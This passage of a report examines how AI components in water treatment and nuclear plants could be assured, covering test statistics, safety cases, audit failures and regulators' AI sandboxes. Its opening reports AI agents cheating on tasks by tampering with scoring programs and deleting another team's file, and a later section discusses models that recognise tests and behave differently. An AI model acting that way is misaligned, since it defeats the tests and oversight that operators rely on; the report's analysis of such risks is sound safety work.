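Infrastructure companies also use general-purpose language models, and outside organisations now publish failure rates for these. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One part of it measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less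 Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Safety integrity band with the same numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | Level 2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | Level 1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | Level 1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | None |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | None |

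These figures come from other tasks and do not establish a safety integrity level for any model. Cheating is different from a dangerous failure at a plant, and the 25 scenarios are not a random sample of what a utility would ask a model to do. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and repeated runs of the same task are not independent demands. The figures are useful only for scale. The best result, 1 in 125, is 80 times the highest failure rate that level 4 allows.

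The true rates of cheating in such tests may also be higher than the published ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its own tests of AI models, and calls its results lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about its own figures. It also found that agents sometimes solve a test with information they would not have in real use, so such a pass is not evidence that the agent can do the job.

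### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a component behaves in a test as it would in the plant. But even conventional software can detect a test and behave differently, as it did in Volkswagen diesel cars that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. An AI model's behaviour can also depend on cues that distinguish a test from real work. This could arise without anyone deliberately programming it, if training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that looked like tests.

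Suppose a language model passes 3,000 tests, but 2,700 of them contain cues that reveal they are tests, such as an artificial file name or unusually tidy instructions. Only the other 300 are evidence about real work, so they support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. The testers may not know which 300 those are. If every test contains a cue, a safe model and a dangerous one could both get perfect scores, and more tests of the same kind would not help tell them apart.

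The chlorine model receives only three measurements, so it has very little information that could distinguish a test from an ordinary day. The problem is more serious for an agent that reads documents and uses tools, because these can reveal that it is being tested. A company can reduce the problem by running the agent on live information while staff continue to make the decisions, then comparing the agent's decisions with theirs. The agent might still encounter signs that its actions have no effect, such as a valve that never moves.

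### What monitoring and change plans can repair

Continuous monitoring deals best with drift in the inputs. The company can compare each month's temperature and turbidity readings with the test data, and may notice that the river has changed long before the component makes a dangerous mistake. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests monitoring a system in service to manage doubts about the setting in which it will run. But the company can detect only changes that affect its measurements, and a new pollutant that uses up chlorine might not affect temperature or turbidity.

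Counting failures is much slower. At one independent demand a day, a rise in the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 would almost certainly produce a failure within a month, but a rise to 1 in 500 could go unnoticed for years. The count would also exclude wrong doses that look normal to the analyser, which accounted for most of the risk in the earlier monitor calculation.

Monitoring also lets a company introduce AI cautiously, as Bishop and colleagues recommend for critical systems in general. The water company could begin with one treatment line in summer, have staff check every dose, and extend the component's role as its record grows. This limits the harm if the safety claim is wrong, but a summer record does not show how the component will perform in winter.

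To allow for retraining, the company and its regulator can agree on a change plan before the component enters service. The plan sets out which changes the company may make, what data and tests each change requires, what result counts as a pass, and when the company must restore the old version. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for medical devices that contain AI. At the water works, a plan could require the company to use fresh verification data for each version and count every failed attempt, so that developers could not keep retraining until one version passed.

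For a small model, the plan could also preserve some of the old evidence. If engineers prove that the new version never requests less chlorine than the old one for the same inputs, the old tests for underdosing still count, but the company must repeat the tests for overdosing. Nobody can make such a comparison across everything a language model might write. If a supplier updates a language model without warning, the utility may not know that its evidence is out of date. Its contract should therefore let it keep a fixed version until it has tested the next one.

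Adelard advises companies to consider, while they are still developing the AI, how they will maintain the justification, because maintaining it may be feasible only for systems that need very few updates. A plan can make each retest quicker and more trustworthy, but it cannot reduce the number of demands that a new version has to pass. If the chlorine model needs retraining every three months, no version will run for the eight years that a claim of 1 in 1,000 requires.

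## How often safety cases and audits have missed dangerous faults

Testing can support only modest claims about how rarely an AI component fails, so a company that wants to use one must rely partly on a safety case, an audit or both. Other industries have used these methods for decades, and both have been used to approve systems that later killed people. A US oversight board publishes figures on how often company auditors do inadequate work. No regulator appears to publish comparable figures for safety cases, so the evidence on them comes mainly from a few closely investigated accidents.

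### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and touched a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a bay low in the fuselage that had no fire suppression system. Manufacturers had created the danger in stages, by fitting the hot pipe in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

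The Nimrod had a safety case, written between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that careful work would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

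BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The hazard that destroyed Nimrod XV230 was in both groups. At meetings in 2004, the company still gave the impression that it had finished the job. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and later classed the fire risk as "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. These failures stemmed from a general assumption that the aircraft must be safe because it had flown for 30 years. Nobody reexamined the hazard even after a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004.

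The Nimrod failure is therefore evidence against independent checking as well as against safety cases. The aircraft had a written safety argument and an outside body to examine it, which is roughly what supporters of the combined approach want for AI.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote enormous documents, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Few people at the Nimrods' home base knew that their aircraft had a safety case, and none had helped to write it. Safety cases also described old aircraft as designed, ignoring decades of wear. A company could easily make the same mistake with an AI component by describing the model as installed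 and the river as it was in the training data, even though the sensors have since aged and the river has changed.

Lord Cullen had already heard much the same complaints about railway safety cases at his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, which killed 31 people. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the task of arguing that a system is safe invites confirmation bias. She began studying safety cases after advising the US inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon explosion, when many people were proposing them for offshore drilling. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. Leveson thinks people who have to make that argument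 tend to overlook evidence against it. Reviewers who follow a fluent argument from beginning to end are prone to the same bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

Leveson prefers prescriptive rules based on past accidents to safety cases. In a mailing-list discussion, Leveson (2014, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*) added that safety cases put too great a burden on regulators, because each company may use a different kind of argument and no inspector can be expert in all of them. She described a European regulator who accepted companies' probability calculations because their systems had become too complex for his staff to understand. He had no answer when she asked how he could tell whether the calculations were right.

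Staffing is another obstacle. By Leveson's figures, Norway had about 100 highly qualified specialists overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500, or one for every 58. She also reported that some American companies promoting safety cases hoped to avoid the detailed procedures they already had to follow.

### Challenge, defeaters and risk cases

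Peter Wilkinson, who helped set up the UK and Australian offshore safety regimes, replied that a good regulator is the remedy for bias. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he writes that both regimes depend on officials who rigorously challenge each safety case, and that Leveson gives this too little attention. Andrew Rae, then a safety researcher at the University of York, made a similar point in another mailing-list discussion, *Measurement + Control* (2013). He thought the only real way to tell whether safety management was good, or merely believed to be good, was to use an outsider with a somewhat adversarial attitude. The Nimrod's independent adviser was an outsider but did not have that attitude.

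In the 2014 discussion, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld doubted that the bias is so serious. He asked why, if it were, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs did not suffer badly from it. Leveson had herself cited civil aviation's excellent safety record, which she credited to prescriptive rules rather than safety cases. The 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 weaken both arguments, because Boeing's own staff had approved much of the aircraft under those rules.

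*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) sets out a method for writing safety cases that includes a search for defeaters, the specific doubts that could undermine a claim. Engineers develop the argument one layer at a time. After each layer, they look for possible challenges, decide how to deal with them and make the necessary changes before continuing. In Hawkins' example, the top claim is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the next layer divides this into the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. A colleague could then object that the list omits a hazard, before anyone has spent months gathering evidence about the three on it. An independent reviewer examines the case later, and the engineers update it when the system or its use changes.

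Hawkins also proposes separating three kinds of argument. The "risk argument" contains only claims about what could cause a hazard or prevent one. Reasons for trusting the evidence, such as the skill of the people who produced it, belong in a linked "confidence argument", and a third argument covers operation. At the hypothetical water works, the risk argument would include the claim that a switch closes the intake during storms, while the training records of the technician who tests the switch would go into the confidence argument. This separation should prevent a large number of certificates from hiding a missing safeguard. But Hawkins demonstrates the method on a simplified pump and does not test whether engineers who use it find more hazards.

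Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would start from the dangers instead of assuming safety. The new name would probably not have changed QinetiQ's failure to read the reports. He also wanted the cases to be short, written in-house and drafted with help from the people who run and maintain the equipment. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, as Haddon-Cave noted in December 2009, and created an independent authority for military airworthiness. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* reports that the ministry later rejected risk cases. The authority's manual, MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, still uses the term "safety cases", though it cites the Nimrod as an example of what to avoid.

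### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Leveson wrote in a 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objected that she gave no source for this and that North Sea data did not support it. But the figures he cited began in the late 1990s, several years after the UK introduced offshore safety cases, so they cannot show what changed. Injury statistics do not help much, because a company's rate of slips and falls is a poor guide to its risk of an explosion.

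Major accidents are so rare that even a large benefit would be hard to detect. Suppose that 100 installations without safety cases would have one major accident between them every ten years on average, and that safety cases would halve this rate. The chance of a decade with no major accident would be about 37% without safety cases (e^−1) and 61% with them (e^−0.5). On the Kemeny and Oppenheim measure used earlier for test evidence, an accident-free decade would score

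(0.61 − 0.37) / (0.61 + 0.37) ≈ 0.24

as evidence that safety cases work, where 1 is the maximum. Researchers would also have to allow for everything else that changed in those ten years, such as newer equipment. (The accident rates are invented.)

Most of the available research therefore relies on people's opinions. A 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra for the UK's Health and Safety Executive, quoted by Wilkinson, found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards better. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing one. Opinions on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

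Habli, Alexander and Hawkins promote safety cases, but in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021) they call the evidence for the method's value poor. The main study of its effectiveness relied entirely on interviews and published literature, and the literature contained very little systematic evidence. Companies rarely share their safety cases, and no manager will pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without. Most other safety activities have the same problem. Habli and colleagues would therefore ask whether safety cases are better than the alternatives, and in which settings, since a company cannot spend the same money on something else. They also want researchers to test rival explanations of how safety cases affect engineers' behaviour, including unfavourable ones.

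Leveson prefers prescriptive rules as an alternative, but these are harder to write for AI because they are based on past accidents, and AI in control loops has hardly any history.

### The record of audits

Financial audits have failed publicly many times. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. For several years, EY relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee as proof of large sums in a Singapore bank, without asking the bank directly. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest entities.

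Official inspections show that weak audits are common. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US-listed companies, found that in 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. That was down from 46% in 2023. The rate for the four largest US firms fell from 26% to 20%. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. An opinion can be correct even without enough evidence behind it, and most of these companies' accounts may have been sound.

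Certifiers have also approved structures that then failed. In September 2018, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, certified that a dam holding mining waste near Brumadinho was stable. The dam collapsed the following January and killed 270 people. The waste suddenly behaved like a liquid. For this kind of failure, the certifier's engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09, below the recommended minimum of 1.3. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility.

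A food auditor can record a fault and still give a good report. In July 2011 an auditor gave Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, 96 points out of 100. Within days people began to fall ill with listeria from its melons, and 33 died. The auditor had noted that the farm washed its melons in water without disinfectant, but the audit criteria did not require it. Mökander concludes from the history of such failures that audits can reduce the risk of unsafe food but never eliminate it, and that box-ticking can even raise the risk by giving false comfort.

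The audits that Lord Cullen examined after Ladbroke Grove had a similar weakness, although the auditors were checking companies against safety cases. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" rather than check what was happening on the ground. They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The sociologist Michael Power, whom Mökander cites, calls financial auditing a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort. This has some value to investors who have to trust a distant company, but it does not protect people who live downstream of a dam.

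Auditing has improved after its failures, as its defenders point out, but learning from disasters is slow, and few disasters are tolerable at a dangerous plant. Enron's collapse led Congress to create the oversight board, and after the Wirecard scandal, Germany tightened its rules on changing auditors and made negligent auditors liable for larger sums. The Brumadinho disaster led to a global standard for mine-waste dams in 2020. Safety engineering has also changed after failures, and the Nimrod inquiry led to a new airworthiness authority. Financial auditing has the advantage of public inspections, which expose weak work before a company collapses. Safety cases have no equivalent, but a regulator could create one by re-examining a random sample each year and publishing how many had serious gaps.

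### Bad methods and bad practice

To decide whether a method or its users were at fault, it helps to ask whether competent people following the method would have caught the problem.

| Failure | What the checkers did | Would the method have caught it if done properly? |
|---|---|---|
| Nimrod, 2006 | Left the fatal hazard unresolved, then approved reports they had not read | Yes, according to Haddon-Cave |
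| Jensen Farms, 2011 | Recorded the lack of disinfectant and gave a high score | No, because the criteria did not require disinfectant |
| Brumadinho, 2019 | Certified a dam despite a low calculated safety factor | Yes, since their own calculation showed the shortfall |
| Wirecard, 2020 | Relied on second-hand proof of bank balances | Yes, since asking the bank is a standard procedure |

By this test, people misapplied a sound method in three of the four cases. This only partly defends the method, because one that people keep misapplying in the same way has a weakness of its own. Cullen and Haddon-Cave found many of the same faults in railway and military safety cases about eight years apart. In all four cases, the checker's client stood to gain from a favourable answer.

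In *Probative Blindness*, Rae and Alexander (2017) offer an explanation that fits both safety cases and audits. Some safety activities make people more confident but cannot reveal a problem. An organisation that relies on them can work hard on safety while its beliefs become less accurate, and capable, well-meaning engineers may increase the risk. Before starting an audit or safety case, a company could guard against this by asking what finding would make it change the plant, because if none would, the exercise can only reassure.

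Four well-known disasters cannot show whether safety cases or audits miss more faults, because there is little record of the ones that worked. Auditors' deficiency rates don't allow a comparison either, since they measure poor work rather than missed dangers, and nobody has counted poor safety cases in the same way. The disasters do give good reason to discount an independent checker's signature unless the checker has read the evidence and tested some of it.

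### Safety cases from AI developers

Developers of the most advanced AI models have begun to adopt the safety case, and may be repeating old mistakes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a March 2026 paper by Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York, compares this work with established engineering practice. Its main criticism is that AI developers usually write the case after they have built the model, to justify releasing it. Developers typically argue that the model is safe because it did nothing dangerous in tests. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests are only part of their evidence.

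Feakins and colleagues also criticise how developers construct the argument. One published template uses test evidence to support the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without any reasoning to connect the two. Other proposals consider only catastrophes, which one defines as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Such a definition leaves it unclear whether a model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard from the start or only once the expected losses are large enough. A 2025 paper by Hilton and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes separate safety cases for different stages of development, which could hide problems that arise between the stages. Feakins and colleagues read the same paper as implying that an organisation's culture matters only for less capable systems, but they think it probably matters more for highly capable ones.

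The proposed safety case follows each hazard through development, release and later use. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, developers could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and add safeguards against requests that still get through. They would then record the remaining risk and name the person who accepted it. The example is only a sketch and does not show that such a case would reveal dangers that the developers' current methods miss.

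Some AI researchers draw the opposite conclusion and would drop safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, argues that they encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that he is describing badly done safety cases, the kind Haddon-Cave called "paper safety". This reply is not fully convincing, because the Nimrod safety case came from the engineering tradition they recommend. But the Nimrod case does support their point about timing. It was written to justify an aircraft designed more than 30 years earlier, when changing the aircraft would have been expensive and people already believed it was safe.

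An infrastructure company that buys a finished model faces the same difficulty, because it cannot influence how the supplier trained the model. But the company can start its own safety case before it designs the limits, alarms and staffing around the model. If it waits until the supplier has installed everything, its engineers will be under pressure to justify the existing arrangement.

### Language models that write the argument

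Companies may also use language models to write or check safety cases, as some in the nuclear industry already do with other licensing documents. In 2025 Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, of NASA's Langley Research Center, examined published proposals for this. They concluded that language models' ability to write or criticise assurance arguments convincingly was at best unproven. Nobody had shown that using the models would save money without an unacceptable loss of quality. Models have improved greatly since the studies they reviewed, so their conclusion is weak evidence of how well a current model would perform. A proper comparison is still needed, ideally one that measures how many planted faults engineers find with and without a model's help.

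Fluent AI-written text is a particular danger in safety cases. Haddon-Cave complained of long, repetitive safety cases written by people who knew little about the aircraft, and a language model can produce such a document in minutes. Reviewers who already struggle to read everything would have even more to get through, and the writing would give them fewer clues about which parts the company's engineers had thought through.

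Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suggest that safety cases may work partly because writing one makes engineers understand their system better. If so, a company that generated its safety case automatically could lose that benefit and end up with a less safe plant, even if the document itself were better.

Searching for doubts is a more promising use of a language model. In the 2024 test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could produce several kinds of defeater for an assurance case. An engineer can check each suggested doubt and loses only time on the poor ones. At the water works, a model's output might include the question of whether a normal chlorine reading means the same thing in cold, cloudy water, which the company's own engineers had missed. The engineers would still have to search for doubts themselves first, because a long machine-generated list can look complete when it isn't.

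## What nuclear regulators require and what their AI trials found

Nuclear regulators examine safety cases more strictly than almost anyone else, so their industry is a good test of whether engineering assurance can accommodate AI. So far they have found no rule that would bar its use. But they reached that view mainly in workshops about hypothetical safety cases, and operating companies still have very few examples of AI in safety-related work to learn from.

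### Goals in Britain, rules in America

British nuclear law mostly sets goals and lets companies decide how to meet them. For example, one of the 36 standard conditions of a nuclear site licence requires the company to control any change to the plant, but doesn't list the changes it may make. A company that wanted to add an AI component would write a safety case for the change and show that the remaining risk was ALARP. For radioactive waste and discharges, it would also have to show that it was using the "best available techniques". ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) notes that the company may consider risks over the plant's whole life. The company could argue, for example, that a robot adds a small risk this year but will empty a decaying waste store several years sooner.

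ONR's inspectors compare the safety case with "relevant good practice", meaning methods and standards that would normally satisfy the law. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, describes a new ONR policy that lets inspectors draw on sources ranging from official codes of practice to other industries and countries. Good practice for AI is only starting to emerge, and it has had neither long use nor close regulatory scrutiny.

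The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes more of its expectations into binding rules than Britain's regulator does. Its regulations have long required reactor protection systems to meet an engineering standard under which a system must still work after any single component fails. The NRC also publishes regulatory guides describing methods it will accept, but a company may propose a different method if it can justify it, so the two countries' approaches differ only in degree.

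Detailed rules cause the most trouble for AI when they specify who must do a job. Nuclear Engineering International, which lists gaps in the NRC's guides, gives the example of radiation protection. A language model could keep track of regulations and write reports, but the guides imply that only certified professionals may do certain tasks. A regulator that set goals instead would ask whether the task was done safely.

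ONR believes its approach accommodates AI better than a rules-based one. But ONR is not a neutral judge of its own approach, and the American evidence suggests that the difference is small. In October 2024 the NRC finished reviewing its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification.

Canada's system lies between the two. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) publishes regulatory documents, such as one on reactor design, that contain both requirements and guidance. A company that departs from the guidance has to explain how it will still meet the requirements.

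Britain is also trying to simplify its system. ONR writes in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026) that Fingleton's review found safety cases had grown in volume and complexity, and the process had become more burdensome than the risks justified. The government accepted all 47 of the review's recommendations in March 2026, but a think tank found significant progress on only ten by the end of September, according to Wangmo. ONR is rewriting the Safety Assessment Principles, which its inspectors use to judge safety cases, and expected to publish the new version in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). ONR therefore has to simplify safety cases while companies want to add AI, which needs more explanation than most technologies.

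### What three regulators agreed in 2024

The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published the main international statement on nuclear AI, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, in 2024. It sorts AI systems by how serious a failure could be and how much the AI does by itself.

| | People can check the output before acting on it | The AI acts with little or no human involvement |
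|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | The company may have more flexibility | The company must keep the model up to date, and staff have less time to step in |
| Failure could significantly affect safety | The company needs a robust way to check outputs, for example when AI helps to design a safety system | The AI must work properly, or a more robust system must protect against its failure |

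A use can look harmless and still add risk. In the regulators' example, an AI system studies maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends doing less maintenance. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, and each time the reactor has to shut down too. Suppose the reactor's protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. If shutdowns rose from one a year to three, the yearly chance of a failed shutdown would triple, although nobody had touched the protection system. (These figures are illustrative.)

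The regulators want companies to use the simplest technology that will do the job, and warn that AI may be the wrong choice. No specific standard exists for an AI system that advises control-room staff. A company would have to find the closest standards, such as those for control rooms and safety software, identify what they don't cover, and deal with the remaining risk.

The regulators also state that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. Confidence may therefore have to come from the design of the whole system, with several independent layers of protection and conventional devices that limit what the AI can do. In effect, they keep the safety case but base much of it on the arguments of engineers who prefer to assure the surrounding system rather than the AI.

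The document is neither a requirement nor guidance, and approval in one country would not bind the other two. It described nuclear standards for AI as unlikely to arrive soon. Co-author Matt Dennis of the NRC later called existing nuclear engineering principles a "perfect starting point", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

The NRC's position has changed little since then. Its November 2026 account of its work describes research, public workshops and cooperation with other regulators, but no new rules specific to AI. NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains that the agency is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its publications, following a presidential order of 29 September 2026. The new term covers the same technologies and does not imply that they surpass human intelligence.

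The IAEA's 2025 survey of nuclear AI is also advisory. It is part of a series of technical reports on good practice and experience, and covers the management of AI from design to retirement, the use of data, and how people interact with the system. In April 2026 the agency was preparing another document on safety and security, according to ONR.

### The 2023 pilot

ONR and the Environment Agency tested these ideas in a regulatory sandbox, where companies and regulators work through a proposed use of a technology before anyone applies for approval. They describe it in their report, *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, as the first in the nuclear industry worldwide. A panel of experts chose two uses of AI, and Adelard wrote a mock safety case for each. Groups of about 15 people then looked for points where each case might fail.

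The first use was finding defects in important metal structures. Human inspectors, helped by modelling, had about a 90% chance of detecting a defect. An AI component could advise them where to look or decide which parts they did not need to inspect. The group wanted companies to start with advice on equipment that did not matter for safety. ONR thought it would be difficult to make machine learning the main argument in a safety case for the most important structures.

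The other use was a robot handling highly radioactive material inside a glovebox, a sealed container that workers normally reach into through built-in gloves. The robot could reduce technicians' exposure to radiation, but its arm might break the container. The group's main engineering solution was to replace the glovebox with a container strong enough to withstand any force the arm could exert, so that safety would no longer depend on the AI choosing the right movement.

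The participants did not think anyone could quantify an AI component's reliability. If its failure could have significant consequences, they recommended setting its probability of failure to 1. In the earlier water works example, where 1% of dangerous doses looked normal to the monitor, a dangerous dose got through about 1.1 times in 10,000 demands. If the company had to assume that the AI component always chose a dangerous dose, that rate would rise to about 1.1 in 100, and the company would need far better protection around the component.

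They also recommended freezing the model. British licence conditions require companies to control changes to a plant and to give staff suitable operating instructions. A model that kept learning would in effect change the plant without anyone's approval, and instructions written for the model's old behaviour might be wrong. The group thought such a model might serve as an aid with no safety role, but that any greater role would be unlikely to be justifiable.

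Participants said staff should at first treat the AI with "a spirit of distrust". But they foresaw that staff who later overruled a trusted AI would have to justify themselves. A company could reduce this pressure by deciding in advance when staff may ignore the AI.

### The 2025–26 sandbox

A second British exercise ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and went into more technical detail. The participating companies were Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services and NNB Generation Company, which is building the Hinkley Point C power station. ONR worked with the Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the defence nuclear regulator. The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy and the inspection company TÜV SÜD also took part.

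The partners studied computer vision for inspecting welds and for characterising radioactive waste, which included measuring sludge and sorting solid items. Every model was frozen and did only one job.

| Task | What the AI component would do | Performance | Other checks | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weld inspection | Decide which radiographs show defects, and which defects require action | Target: detect 90% of the defects that require action, with 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews flagged images and a sample of the cleared ones | About £20 million for a typical new power station |
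| Sludge measurement | Estimate from video how runny the sludge is, and advise how far to fill a container | Target: judge at least two of every three drops correctly | Qualified staff make the final decision | £100–500 million |
| Waste sorting | Recognise particular items so that more radioactive waste goes to the right place | About 80% detection at present | A gamma-ray detector checks the items that the AI identifies | More than £400 million if widely applied |

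The weld target is the industry's current standard, and a company could meet it with a fairly small test. If a model found all 29 defects in a test, testers could be 95% confident that it would find at least 90% of similar ones, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. But good manufacturing produces few defects, so even 29 realistic examples of each kind may be hard to collect. The developers had also trained and tested their models only on images of defects, so their tests could not measure how often a model would raise a false alarm on a sound weld.

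A radiographer who checks only a sample of the images the AI has cleared will catch few of its misses. Suppose a project has 100 defects that require action and the AI misses ten. If the radiographer rechecks a random 5% of the cleared images, her sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of the ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The safety case would have to explain why the defects she doesn't catch would not lead to a dangerous leak, perhaps because later pressure tests would find them.

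Waste sorting had the biggest gap between the AI's performance and what the company needed. The existing manual process sends no items to the wrong place, and the company wants to keep it that way while working faster. The gamma-ray detector can catch items the AI wrongly picks out, but if it measures only the items the AI picks out, it will not catch the ones the AI overlooks.

For each use, the partners drafted part of a safety case around three claims: engineers have defined the system's requirements well enough, the system meets them at first, and it will keep meeting them. They had a different difficulty with each claim.

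The requirements, like those for most trained models, can never be quite complete. The company also has to choose between kinds of error. For example, a weld-inspection model that flags more images will miss fewer defects but create more unnecessary work.

Initially showing that these models work was easier than it would be for a general-purpose model, because an expert can look at a radiograph and see whether the marked defect is real. There is no such simple test for a model that does many jobs.

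The third claim depends on what changes after installation. ONR wants companies to have a way of deciding which changes matter, but it would not demand a complete retest after every change. A company that moved a model to another task would have to reassess the safety case, even if the new task looked similar. Companies could begin with strict controls and relax some once they had records of how often the AI made each kind of error.

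The partners found "no fundamental reasons" why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation. Whether either use can meet safety requirements will depend on its detailed design. ONR says that the findings are not a formal regulatory position and an independent team will assess any future application.

The finding gives companies less reason to fear that British regulators will reject this kind of AI on principle, but it is much weaker evidence that a finished system would pass. The partners had limited information and only seven months, and one of the project's stated aims was to accelerate deployment. Before the 2023 pilot, the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had warned ONR that many applications fail in the CAA's sandboxes, but neither nuclear exercise ended in an outright rejection of a use. In several of the 2025–26 examples, other steps in the work already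 reduced the consequences of an AI error.

A lack of expertise may be a more immediate obstacle. Each company must have staff who understand the AI well enough to be what regulators call an "intelligent customer", and ONR found that such knowledge is scarce in the nuclear industry.

### An international trial of anomaly detection

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, ran a similar exercise with regulators and technical bodies from seven countries. The NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* describes a workshop in Toronto in October 2025, where about 30 people considered a hypothetical AI system that monitors a plant's data in real time and reports anything unusual. Such a system could warn staff of a problem early and might save money.

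According to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, the participants concluded that explainability alone is not enough where failure could seriously affect safety. They still wanted AI systems to "show their working" in a form that people can measure and audit. One reason explainability is not enough is that an AI component can miss a fault. Its explanation can help an engineer decide whether to believe a report that a pump is vibrating abnormally, but if it overlooks the vibration, there is no alarm to explain.

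Participants discussed a riskier use, in which a company would rely on AI to justify running its plant closer to the operating limits. For this use, they insisted on several different barriers against an accident. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), one option was to check the AI's output against fixed rules or a model of the plant's physics. Another was to keep the conventional method and use the AI only as a second opinion.

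They also worried that if regulators could see live data on a plant's condition, people might begin to expect regulators to notice problems, which could blur the operating company's legal responsibility.

The exercise recommended working groups to write guidance on testing AI, setting limits on its use and training staff. NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* reports that the project held another workshop in South Korea in May 2026, with about 40 people from eight countries. The project's conclusions carry some weight because regulators, companies and developers agreed on them. However, nobody tested a working system, and the agreement is not wholly independent because ONR took part in this project as well as its own.

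### Adelard's route map

The route map that Adelard wrote for ONR is more cautious about timing. Adelard rates AI in plant control systems in two ways. One rating depends on how much the AI does by itself:

| Level of autonomy | Relative risk |
|---|---|
| Information | Low |
| Advice | Low |
| Limited control | Medium |
| Full autonomy | High |

The other, described earlier, combines the effect of a failure on safety functions with how detectable the failure is:

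| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failure | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failure | Low | Medium | High |

The ratings for autonomy and consequences can differ. A language model that advises staff during an emergency rates low for autonomy but high for consequences, because a plausible wrong answer could be undetectable and have a significant effect. Adelard acknowledges that advice can be very risky if it misleads staff about a critical decision. A company would be wise to use the higher rating.

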